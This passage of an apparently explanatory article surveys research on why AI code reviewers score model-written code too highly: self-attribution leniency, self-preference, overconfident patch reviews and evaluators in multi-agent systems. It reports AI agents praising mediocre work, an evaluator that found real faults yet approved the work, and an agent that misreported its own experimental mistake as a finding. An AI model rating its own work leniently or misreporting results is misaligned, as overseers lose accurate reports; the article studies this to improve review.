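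Telling the model who wrote the work had a stronger effect in an older study of text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 choose between summaries of news articles. When the researchers swapped the author labels, the models' preference for their own summaries reversed on one set of articles. The difference could come from the older models, from the use of text rather than code, or from the task, because a label may sway a choice between two similar summaries more than a rating of one patch.

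### Longer reasoning and possible causes

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the harmfulness of code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. In some cases the bias was weaker with longer reasoning, which they suggest may be because the tool removes the reasoning from the record, so the conversation the model later judges is less like the one it produced.

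Nobody has established the cause. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) may offer a clue. It tested whether models correct an error in their own output as often as the same error in outside input. On average, 14 open models that don't reason before answering missed 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch.

On two sets of mathematics problems, models wrote words that signal a correction 74% and 180% more often after errors from outside than after their own. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after a model's own error made a correction more likely. The models could therefore correct the error, but their own text seldom prompted them to do so. Tsui attributes this to training data with few examples of a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. If code review works the same way, an agent that has just written a faulty function would tend to continue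 as though the function were sound. Extending the mathematics results to code ratings is a guess, however, and Khullar and colleagues found the bias in models that do reason first.

### Why tests on stored code understate the problem

Testers usually evaluate a reviewer on stored, labelled patches from other models or from people. Even if they insert these patches into the conversation as if the reviewer had written them, they can miss most of the bias.

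Khullar and colleagues inserted GPT-5's patches into conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, as though Claude had produced them. The AUROC stayed at 0.99, compared with 0.89 to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated the patches in its own conversation. Both the reviewer and the authorship differ in this comparison, so it is weak evidence by itself. But across many pairings of reviewer and author, the gap between the two settings was largest when the reviewer and author were the same model.

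In many pairings, moving the code into the model's own turn raised the scores only of patches the reviewer had written. This also rules out the simpler explanation that models just give harsher marks when asked to judge a user's code, since the move would then have raised the scores of all patches.

The average effect could reverse on other kinds of stored material. When ready-made essays about ethical dilemmas appeared as the model's own work, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated them an average of 0.74 points more leniently, but seven of the ten models rated them more harshly, by up to 2.42 points. A company that tested only on such material could conclude that its reviewer rated its own work too harshly.

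A pass mark chosen by testing a reviewer on stored patches may be too low for patches the reviewer has just written. Suppose a reviewer gives five stored faulty patches scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so a pass mark of 7 rejects them all. In daily use, the reviewer rates patches it has just written. If it scores each faulty one two points higher, two of the five pass. To find this out in advance, the company would have to have the model write and rate patches in the same conversation.

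### Whether models are lenient without the cue

A model could also be lenient towards its own patches in a new session, where nothing in the conversation marks them as its own. Gabriel Wu raised this in an online discussion of the paper and proposed a way to measure it. Comparing the scores that one reviewer gives to its own patches and to another model's isn't enough, because one author may write better code. Wu's comparison uses two models, A and B, each of which rates both sets of patches. Written for correctness scores, where S(A, B) is the average score that A gives to B's patches, it is:

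leniency = [S(A, A) + S(B, B)] ÷ 2 − [S(A, B) + S(B, A)] ÷ 2

Suppose A writes better code and B marks more strictly. A gives its own patches 8 and B's patches 6, while B gives A's patches 7 and its own patches 5. The scores they give themselves average 6.5, and so do the scores they give each other, so the formula puts leniency at zero, even though A rating its own work two points above B's looks like favouritism.

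Khullar and colleagues compared how models rated their own patches and those of other models. Reviewers were hardly more generous to their own patches when the patch was in a user's message, but clearly more generous when it was in the model's own turn. In this test, the leniency depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation, not on the code.

In the same ratings, most reviewers appeared to score GPT-5's patches lower than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. Average ratings on this task may therefore be a poor guide to which model writes better code, even though GPT-5's ratings separated its own correct and faulty patches almost perfectly.

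### A new session against a second look

Song's Cross-Context Review experiment, with its 150 planted errors, tested whether a fresh-context review finds more of them than the alternatives. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces of work in Korean (besides the ten programs, there were ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts) and also reviewed them, three times under each condition. The table gives F1 as a percentage:

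| Review condition | What the reviewer sees | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-context review | Only the finished work | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Single same-session review | The whole conversation | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded | 27.1 |
| New session with the request | The original request and the work | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Second same-session review | The whole conversation and the first review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

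If a fresh-context review and a second same-session review were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the table about four times in 1,000. If a fresh-context review and a single same-session review were likewise equal, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed 1.5 points about 26 times in 100. So the experiment supports opening a new session for a second review, but it doesn't show that a new session is better for the first review.

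The first version of the paper made the stronger claims that the fresh-context review ranked first in all three runs and was significantly better than every other condition. While reusing the records, Song found that the fresh-context review had ranked first only in run 1, the only run the original tests had covered. Song also found that 92% of the error descriptions in the third run of single same-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that had saved the results. Song excluded that run because it was no longer possible to confirm that the model had written them.

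That run scored 19.4%, the lowest of the three single-review runs, so excluding it narrowed the fresh-context lead. The revision withdraws the claims that the ranking held in every run and that fresh-context review had a general advantage over single reviews and over new sessions with the request. It also withdraws the claims about particular kinds of work and error, and removes some figures that the first version wrongly attributed to Tsui.

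The revised result doesn't show that a fresh-context review and a single same-session review are equally good. Fresh-context scores ranged from 23.7% to 37.2% across runs, and with only 30 pieces of work, a moderate advantage could easily go undetected. For the ten programs, the average F1 was 40.7% in a fresh context and 37.0% in a single same-session review, but Song didn't test whether that difference was significant.

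Language also complicates the comparison. Same-session reviews were in Korean, like the conversations before them, while reviews in new sessions were in English. Claude may review better in English, which would favor the new sessions. But the program that matched findings to planted errors compared them with Korean descriptions, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit.

Song's weak result for new sessions is compatible with the strong effect on ratings that Khullar and colleagues found. Song counted findings and didn't ask for scores, and a reviewer could list the same problems in both settings but give a higher mark in the original conversation. Song also planted the errors, so the same-session reviewer wasn't judging its own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged their own output, so Song's design may have missed much of that bias.

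### More rounds of review

If one fresh review finds some of the errors, a developer may want to send the code through again. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested this on the same 30 pieces with the same model. All the reviews took place in fresh sessions, but the second round differed in what carried over from the first. The figures are averages per piece, each of which contained five planted errors:

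| Arrangement | Planted errors found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Second round with the reviewer's questions and an author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Second round with the reviewer's questions only | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Second round with nothing from the first | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

The single review has a higher F1 here than in the earlier experiment because Song had improved the matching program, which now handles Korean word endings better. The follow-up still cites the first version's lead over single same-session reviews. Song has since withdrawn that claim, but the follow-up's own comparisons don't depend on it.

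A second round found a few more errors but raised many more false alarms. With questions and answers, it found one more planted error for about every nine new false alarms, and in half of the pieces it found no more planted errors. Song's explanation is that the model finds the easy errors in the first round, then reports speculative problems because it is asked for new ones. In one program, one of the second round's seven new findings was a planted error, and the others included style issues and unlikely edge cases.

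The questions and answers also distracted the reviewer. In a pilot, three of four new findings in one review criticised the author's answers instead of the work. Telling the reviewer not to criticise the answers only reduced the average number of false alarms from 11.4 to 10.5.

Some of the false alarms may have been real errors that nobody planted, though Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and found none. F1 may also be the wrong measure for some developers. Before the booking service starts to take payments, its developer could reasonably choose to check nine false alarms to find one more real bug.

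Spending the extra computing time on separate reviews gave the best result. Song ran three independent fresh reviews and kept only the findings that at least two of them reported, which raised F1 from 0.376 with one review to 0.393. The gain is small, and Song didn't test whether it was significant. The method in the last row of the table also uses two independent reviews, but it keeps every finding from both and has the lowest F1, so how a developer combines the reviews matters as much as how many there are.

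### What a new session fixes and what it leaves

A new session removes the earlier conversation from the reviewer's input, along with the cue that raised the ratings in Khullar and colleagues' tests. Anthropic's Claude Code guide, *Best practices*, recommends starting one because the model "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". The case for a new session is stronger for scoring code than for listing its errors, where the measured advantage over a single same-session review is small and uncertain.

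The developer of the booking service can measure the effect directly. Claude Code lets a user rewind a conversation to an earlier prompt, so the developer can request the audit five times from the point where the agent finished and five times in new sessions, using the same prompt. Given the noise assumed earlier for the weighted total, a gap of more than about 0.55 to 1 point between the two averages would be distinguishable from chance. The gap would show how much the conversation changes the score for this service, but not whether either score is right.

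A reviewer in a new session also needs to know what the developer wanted. Anthropic suggests giving it the plan and a statement of what counts as a finding, so that it knows the intent without seeing the author's reasoning. In Song's experiment, reviewers that received the original request did no better than those without it. But they could find most of the planted errors, such as a date function that treated Saturday as a working day, by reading the work alone. A reviewer can't tell that the agent left out a feature without knowing that the developer asked for it.

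When Claude Code runs a review in a separate context, the findings go back to the session that wrote the code, which can then decide what to fix. Some leniency may return at this point, because that session still contains the whole conversation and might dismiss a valid finding about its own work. It might also act on too many findings. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that acting on all of them leads to needless code. A developer who reads the findings before the agent acts on them can catch both mistakes.

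A new session of the same model still has the same gaps in its knowledge. Suppose the agent wrote the payment code assuming that the payment company never sends the same notice twice. A new session may well make the same assumption and approve code that records one payment as two. A test that sends the notice twice would expose the fault, and a review by a different model might. If the model favours code written in its own style, it will also do so in a new session.

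## Whether models prefer code they wrote themselves

Code keeps its author's style, so a model that reviews its own code in a new session could still show self-preference, scoring the code higher than its quality justifies.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may prefer its own code when that code is better. Suppose the booking agent and a second model each write the same ten functions. The agent then compares the versions without knowing who wrote them and picks its own seven times. If all seven of those versions are better, the agent judged fairly, but if only five are, it gave itself two undeserved wins. It picks its own code 70% of the time in both cases, so a tester also needs to estimate how often the agent's code is better.

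### Correcting for quality

For code, tests can supply that estimate. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models write Java and Python functions. Each model then judged the correctness of its own functions, the other models' functions and some that people had written. The researchers first dropped problems with unreliable tests, including nine Java problems whose tests accepted an empty function. They calculated a bias coefficient for each pairing of judge and author:

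bias coefficient = (functions approved − functions that passed the tests) ÷ functions judged

If a judge approves eight of ten functions and only five pass, the coefficient is 0.3, which means the judge is too generous. The table gives the Java results for the five most reliable judges. The middle column is a simple average over the seven other models.

| Judge | Its own code | Other models' code | Human-written code |
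|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.26 | −0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.72 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.37 | 0.45 | −0.27 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 0.26 | 0.34 | −0.42 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.36 |

Three of the five judges rated their own code more harshly than other models' code. Only GPT-4 Turbo favoured its own code by a statistically significant margin, and Crupi and colleagues class the effect as negligible. With yes/no verdicts, however, any gap of less than about 15 percentage points between approval rates counts as negligible, and a gap close to that limit could matter to a developer. Their significance test also compared only the verdicts, without adjusting for whether the code passed its tests.

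The coefficient doesn't fully remove the effect of quality. Suppose a judge treats every author the same and has the error rates GPT-4 Turbo had across all the Java code, approving half of faulty functions and rejecting 28% of correct ones. Its coefficient is 0.27 for an author whose code is correct 30% of the time and 0.03 for an author whose code is correct 60% of the time. The judge appears to favour the weaker author only because more of that author's code is faulty, so the judge wrongly approves more of it.

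All the human-written functions passed the tests, so their coefficient can't be above zero, and −0.47 means that GPT-4 Turbo rejected 47% of them. That is still much more than the 28% of correct functions it rejected overall, but the human functions also covered problems that the models couldn't solve, whose solutions may be harder to judge.

Where no test can settle which answer is better, testers can use trusted quality judgements instead. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, propose the DBG score, named after the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge:

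DBG score = share of wins a judge gives its own answers − share of wins the gold judgement gives them

The experiments used prose, and a panel of three other models supplied the gold judgement. In one comparison between Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, the panel gave Qwen 54.5% of the wins and Llama 45.5%. Qwen gave itself 52.3%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points. Llama gave itself 50.0%, so its score is +4.5. Without the panel's figures, Qwen would look like the biased judge, because Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the wins.

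The score is only as reliable as the panel's judgments, which agreed with those of human annotators on 74% of 100 answer pairs. If the panel and the judge both prefer long answers, that shared preference counts as quality in the score.

A neutral third judge offers another correction. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, used one to test preferences about code. Models X and Y each solve a set of problems, and X, Y and an outside model Z all judge the same pairs of solutions, in the same order and without authors' names. Two differences then matter:

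X's self-preference = share of pairs X awards to X − share Z awards to X

combined self-preference = share of pairs X awards to X − share Y awards to X

If all the judges prefer X's code, that shared preference cancels out in the combined figure. The figure doesn't require a third judge, but it can't show which of the two models is responsible for any self-preference. Wu's leniency formula applies the same idea to scores instead of choices between solutions.

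### Whether models recognise their own code

Early research linked self-preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own output from that of other models or people. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* tested both on summaries of news articles. According to Barkhordar and Thapa, GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time in that study, and models favoured their own summaries more as fine-tuning improved their recognition. A model may still favour its own text without recognising it, for example because the wording is familiar.

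Barkhordar and Thapa tested recognition on short Python programs. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast) solved problems from three public collections. In one test, each model saw a single solution and had to answer whether it had written it. A third of the solutions were its own, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 66.7% of the time. To correct for this, the researchers used balanced accuracy:

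balanced accuracy = (share of own solutions claimed + share of others' solutions disowned) ÷ 2

Guessing or always answering "no" would score 50%. The five models scored between 49% and 58% on the three collections. Only two of the 15 results were distinguishable from chance after correction for multiple comparisons, and both came from Grok. In its best result, Grok labeled 89% of its own solutions as its own, but it also did so for 72% of other models' solutions.

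The models differed much more in how readily they claimed code as their own. GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 attempts, and Claude Haiku claimed at most 6% of solutions, while Grok and Gemini claimed between 58% and 97%. Claude Haiku's raw accuracy on one collection was 65.7%, slightly worse than always answering "no".

In a second test, each model saw its own solution next to another model's and had to pick the one it had written. Some of the results were far from 50%, in both directions:

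| Judge | Other author | Judge's solution is the longer one | Judge picks its own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 47.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |

Claude Haiku seems to recognise its code when the alternative is DeepSeek's, but it usually picks GPT-5's code as its own. The simplest explanation is that most of the models pick whichever solution is longer and better documented. Across all 14 pairings, a judge's accuracy correlated strongly (0.93) with how often its own solution was the longer one. GPT-5 relied more on documentation than on length. Always choosing the longer solution would have identified GPT-5's code against Grok's 97.5% of the time, more often than GPT-5 did.

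Models also confidently misidentified other authors. When GPT-5.3-Codex was shown one solution by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and told both names, it correctly picked the one by Opus only 7.8% of the time. It usually attributed the solution with a docstring (a written description at the start of a function) to Opus, but Opus had added one to only 7 of its 257 solutions. Claude Haiku documents 98% of its solutions, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have expected Opus to do the same. It may also have assumed that the stronger model wrote the more polished code.

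A prompt can easily make judges seem to recognize who wrote a solution when they don't. An early version of this test listed the authors' names in the same order as their solutions, and most judges scored 86% to 99% from the order alone.

### Claude Haiku's preference and its disappearance

A model can favour its own code without recognising it, so Barkhordar and Thapa tested preference separately. They showed the judges two unlabelled solutions and told them to choose the better one, considering correctness first and disregarding comments and formatting. Of four pairs of models, only one showed a clear self-preference, with Claude Haiku favouring its own code over DeepSeek's.

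The researchers then removed the docstrings, comments and type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) from every solution, gave local variables neutral names such as v_0, and standardised the formatting. The same share of solutions passed the tests as before. The table shows how often each judge chose Claude Haiku's solution over DeepSeek's:

| Version of the code | Claude Haiku judges | Gemini judges | DeepSeek judges |
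|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Stripped | 47.8% | 48.9% | 43.5% |

On the original code, Claude Haiku chose its own solution 11.8 points more often than Gemini did. Correctness doesn't explain the gap, because the combined self-preference was about the same on pairs where both solutions passed or both failed. On the stripped code, the gap was −1.1 points.

Much of the preference was for documentation. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude Haiku chose the documented one 84% of the time, despite the instruction to disregard comments. It also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when comparing Gemini's code with DeepSeek's, neither of which it had written. Claude Haiku showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which is also well documented.

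A model can therefore seem to prefer its own code because it prefers the style that code is written in. Claude Haiku would probably give the same advantage to well-documented code from a person or another company's model. Whether this counts as bias depends on what the score measures. In the booking service's audit, good comments should raise the documentation score but not the correctness score.

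The same experiment showed that the outside judge's own preferences can distort the results of the third-judge method. With Claude Haiku as the outside judge, DeepSeek appeared to favour its own code by 11.4 points and Gemini to penalise its own by 6.7. Their combined figure, which doesn't depend on the outside judge, was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Claude Haiku's preference for documented code had made the two models look biased in opposite directions. Claude Haiku's apparent 11.8-point bias towards its own code depends in the same way on Gemini's preferences, but the combined figure for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek was nearly as large, at 11.0.

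Stripping also weakened the judges' apparent ability to recognise their own code. GPT-5's success rate at telling its own solution from Grok's fell from 81.9% to 45.2%. A small program trained to tell authors apart still identified GPT-5's stripped solutions in 93% to 96% of pairs, so the code still contained signs of its author that the models didn't use when asked to identify it.

There is good evidence against a deeper self-preference in these models, but it is less certain that the result holds for others. GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the judges, and the solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines. On stripped code, the combined figure for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek was still 4.3 points. With 184 pairs, that isn't distinguishable from zero, but a small effect is still possible. The researchers removed all the surface features together, so they can't tell which mattered most.

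### Judging whole coding sessions

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) evaluates entire coding-agent sessions, including the agent's messages, edits, commands and final code. The sessions come from 16 programming scenarios, each with a neutral simulated user and an irritable one. To check for self-preference, the paper compares sessions by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice, once with each model as the judge.

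The two judges picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge picked the agent from its own family, and in 5%, each picked the other agent. The disagreements divide as follows:

| What the judges compared | Each favoured its own family | Each favoured the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness of the session | 11 | 0 |
| Final result | 7 | 3 |
| Use of tools | 7 | 2 |
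| Following instructions | 3 | 2 |
| Avoidable mistakes | 1 | 0 |

If neither judge had favoured its own family, the two columns should have been about equal, and chance alone would rarely produce a split of 29 to 7. However, comparisons from the same session aren't fully independent, which weakens the evidence somewhat. Pleasantness, the most subjective of the five measures, accounts for half of the excess of self-favouring disagreements (11 of 22).

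The difference between 18% and 5% gives a combined self-preference of about 13 points, close to the 11 points for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. Podivilov and colleagues had no outside judge for this check, so we don't know how much each judge contributed. They also didn't rewrite the sessions in a common style, so each judge may have preferred a way of explaining work that its own family uses, which would fit the result for pleasantness.

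Both judges preferred GPT-5.5 on average, and their scores differed by about 4% of the full range. Self-preference of this size matters most when two candidates have close scores, such as the two booking services with totals of 7.45 and 7.20.

*CodeAlignBench* (2025) found no consistent effect in a smaller check on code. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each judged whether code by Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed developers' instructions. GPT-5 wrote none of the code, so Sonnet's self-preference can be measured as the lead Sonnet gave its own code over Gemini's minus the lead GPT-5 gave Sonnet's code. Across two programming languages and two settings, the differences were +7.3, −0.4, −1.7 and −3.4 percentage points. Only the first is clearly positive, which is weak evidence of a general bias.

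### When the judge's own code is wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from harmful self-preference by using tasks with checkable answers, including a set of Python problems. They examined pairs of answers in which one was right and the other wrong. On the Python problems, models that wrote better code also tended to judge it more accurately (a correlation of 0.90). When the largest models preferred their own code, they were right in more than 80% of cases.

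In the remaining cases, where a large model's own code was wrong and the alternative was right, the model still chose its own roughly 50% to 75% of the time. These are the cases where a developer most needs a reviewer. If the booking agent has misunderstood how refunds work, it may write a faulty refund function and also fail to see why another version is correct.

Such a mistake need not involve favouritism, though. A judge that doesn't understand refunds might be just as easily fooled by a third model's faulty function. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same task:

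excess self-preference = support for own wrong answer − support for another model's wrong answer

Support is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over the right one. If the booking agent supports its own faulty refund function 40% of the time and another model's faulty version 35% of the time, only five points remain as possible self-preference. These are some of the results for Python code:

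| Judge | Support for its own faulty code | Excess self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 8.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.1% | −0.4 points |

Seven of the eleven judges tested on code voted for their own faulty code more often than for other models' faulty code, by a statistically significant margin of 1 to 10 points. The smallest model voted for its own faulty code half the time, but this was due to poor judgment rather than bias, because it did the same for other models' faulty code. Qwen2.5 72B had the largest margin, although its rate of voting for its own faulty code was among the lower ones.

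Across all the tasks, mostly prose, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, about half of the earlier cases of self-preference remained significant. Only 10.4% of the measured effect exceeded the new baseline. The case that started this line of research, on news summaries, did not remain significant. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave more support to other models' inferior summaries than to their own inferior ones.

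The baseline has its own weakness, because two faulty programs can be faulty to different degrees. If one fails on a rare input and the other fails on every input, a fair judge would support the first more often. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they matched answers or models more closely, though with more statistical noise.

The two studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned step by step before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter baseline, found inconsistent effects, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more. Reasoning may mainly make a judge more accurate, which would lower the raw self-preference figure without changing how much the judge favours its own work.

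### Why studies of prose disagree

Studies of prose disagree on whether models favor their own writing or judge it more harshly. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on 100 everyday requests, only 3% of which involved code. Two other models first scored every answer, and the researchers kept pairs with nearly equal scores. They then showed each pair in both orders and compared how often a judge chose its own answer both times with how often it chose a given answer both times when other models had written the pair.

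Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. More capable judges were not necessarily neutral.

Style may explain part of this spread. In the baseline, either of the two answers can be the given one, so the figure averages at most 50% and mainly reflects how firmly a judge holds to its choices. The baseline doesn't correct for a preference for long or detailed answers. A model that prefers detail would get a negative score if it writes briefly and a positive one if it writes at length. DeepSeek-V3 behaved like the brief writer in Barkhordar and Thapa's tests, where it wrote terse code and chose the other author's solution in most cases against every opponent.

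Two further findings suggest that self-preference comes partly from style and general impressions. Chen, Wang and colleagues had a separate model rewrite both answers in the same style, which cut one judge's DBG score from 18.7% to 7.2%. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the most biased judges by having them choose a winner on each of five qualities before giving an overall verdict.

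A preference for any model-written text can also look like self-preference. Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model descriptions of products, papers and films. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. After adjustment for how much all the judges liked each author's text, the models' extra preference for their own text was only 1.9 percentage points, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The five models date from 2024 or earlier.

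Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list. Without author labels, the judges slightly preferred other models' sets to their own. They scored a set higher when it was labeled as their own and lower when it was labeled as another model's, regardless of which model had selected it. Labels had much less effect on ratings of code patches in Khullar and colleagues' tests, so this result may not apply to code review.

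A model might also defend its work by refusing corrections. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with written drafts that broke a simple rule, such as a requirement to use only capital letters. A program confirmed that the proposed edits fixed the faults. Models rejected 15.3% of valid edits to drafts they had just written, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same edits in a new conversation. With 85 drafts, the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 percentage points. The edits were also simpler than most code fixes, and an agent that accepts a correction to its capitalization might still resist a finding that its payment design is wrong.

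The developer of the booking service can test how much style affects an audit. A script removes the comments, docstrings and type hints from a copy of the code and renames its local variables, and the tests confirm that the copy still works. The developer then requests several correctness scores for each version in new sessions. A lower average for the stripped copy would suggest that presentation had raised the original score, although comments can also help a reviewer understand difficult code. The maintainability and documentation scores should fall regardless, because they partly measure comments and clear names.

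## Why model-written code receives scores that are too high

In the tests on code, self-preference rarely exceeded 15 percentage points. Reviews of larger changes can be too generous by two or three times that much, so most of the excess must have other causes.

### Predicted and actual success on 100 tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well coding agents predict whether a patch works. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, which has harder software problems than SWE-bench, with changes that average 107 lines across four files. An agent wrote a patch for each task. A new agent running on the same model then received the task description, the patch and the patched repository. It could read and search the files but couldn't run the tests, and it estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

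Kaddour and colleagues also asked for an estimate before any agent had written code. The last column gives the AUROC of the estimates made after review:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Average estimate before any code | Average estimate after review | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.55 |

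The reviews overestimated success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Raising the pass mark would help little, because the estimates hardly separated good patches from bad ones. In 72% of the reviews of failed patches, the reviewer estimated at least a 70% chance of success. On average, 72 of every 100 patches failed, so a team that merged every patch rated at least 70% would accept about 52 of the 72 failed patches.

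Some of the failed patches may have been correct, because a project's tests can check for details that the task description leaves out. But this would explain the whole gap only if 47% to 71% of the failed patches, depending on the model, were correct.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before any code existed, an agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the solution depended on the exact name of an option in another program, which the agent could not look up. The reviewing agent saw a tidy patch that handled different software versions, considered its logic sound and put the chance of success at 82%, but the patch failed.

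The averages support this explanation less well than the example does. Claude's average estimate was slightly lower after review than before any code existed, and Gemini's was much lower. The models' estimates seem to start out too high, and reading the patch doesn't correct them.

The agents were more doubtful when they judged unfinished work. Claude's average estimate was 58% when the author agent was a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters, then 61% for the finished patch. The drop during the work averaged 46 points for patches that went on to pass and 38 points for those that failed, so it wasn't a useful warning of failure. Claude's estimates therefore seem to depend more on whether the work looks complete than on whether it is correct.

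The reviews took place in new sessions, so self-attribution bias can't explain the results. To check for self-preference, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini also review each other's patches, with 25 in each sample:

| Reviewer | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. By Wu's leniency formula, the two models rated their own patches an average of only two points higher than they rated each other's, which suggests little favouritism. Even the lowest figure in the table, GPT's 51% for Gemini's patches, is more than twice the 22% of tasks that Gemini solved in the full test.

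Neither reviewer judged patches by people, so the models could still share a preference for model-written work.

The tasks in this series include graphic design and research planning as well as coding, so the finding is only indirect evidence about code scores. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra misread its own mistake, reporting these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the report would have no reason to suspect that the experiment's set-up was at fault.

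### An evaluator that excused the faults it found

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a system in which several Claude agents build a whole application over several hours. When the engineer asked agents to evaluate their own work, they confidently praised it, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good.

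The engineer therefore gave the evaluation to a separate agent. This helped, but the new evaluator was also generous towards model-written work. In early trials it tested only the obvious features and missed faults in unusual cases. It also found real problems, argued that they weren't serious and approved the work anyway. Many code reviews could go wrong in this second way, because a reviewer that lists a fault still has to decide how much it matters, so its findings can be accurate while its score is too high.

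For web page designs, the evaluator scored four criteria:

- design quality, meaning whether the page works as a coherent whole
- originality, with explicit penalties for generic layouts
- craft, such as spacing and colour contrast
- functionality, meaning whether users can find and do what they need

Anthropic gives no figures for the weights, but design quality and originality counted for more than craft and functionality, because Claude already did well on the last two. This makes a lenient total less likely. Suppose a page scores 5 for design quality, 4 for originality, and 9 each for craft and functionality. Its total is 6.75 with equal weights, but 5.85 if design quality and originality are weighted 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each. The engineer chose the weights to push the author agent towards bolder designs, so they reflect where Claude was weak rather than how much each quality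 matters to a user.

For complete applications, the criteria became product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each had a minimum score, and a stage failed if it scored below the minimum on any criterion. Before each stage, the author and the evaluator agreed in writing on what the finished work should do. The agreement for one stage, which covered a level editor for a game, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then used the running application through a browser, checked the database, and reported whatever didn't behave as agreed.

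In a comparison run, a single agent without an evaluator built an application for making simple video games. The screens looked much as the engineer had expected, but using the application revealed that the game's characters didn't respond to any keys, and nothing on screen explained why. The full system cost over 20 times as much and produced a game that the engineer could play.

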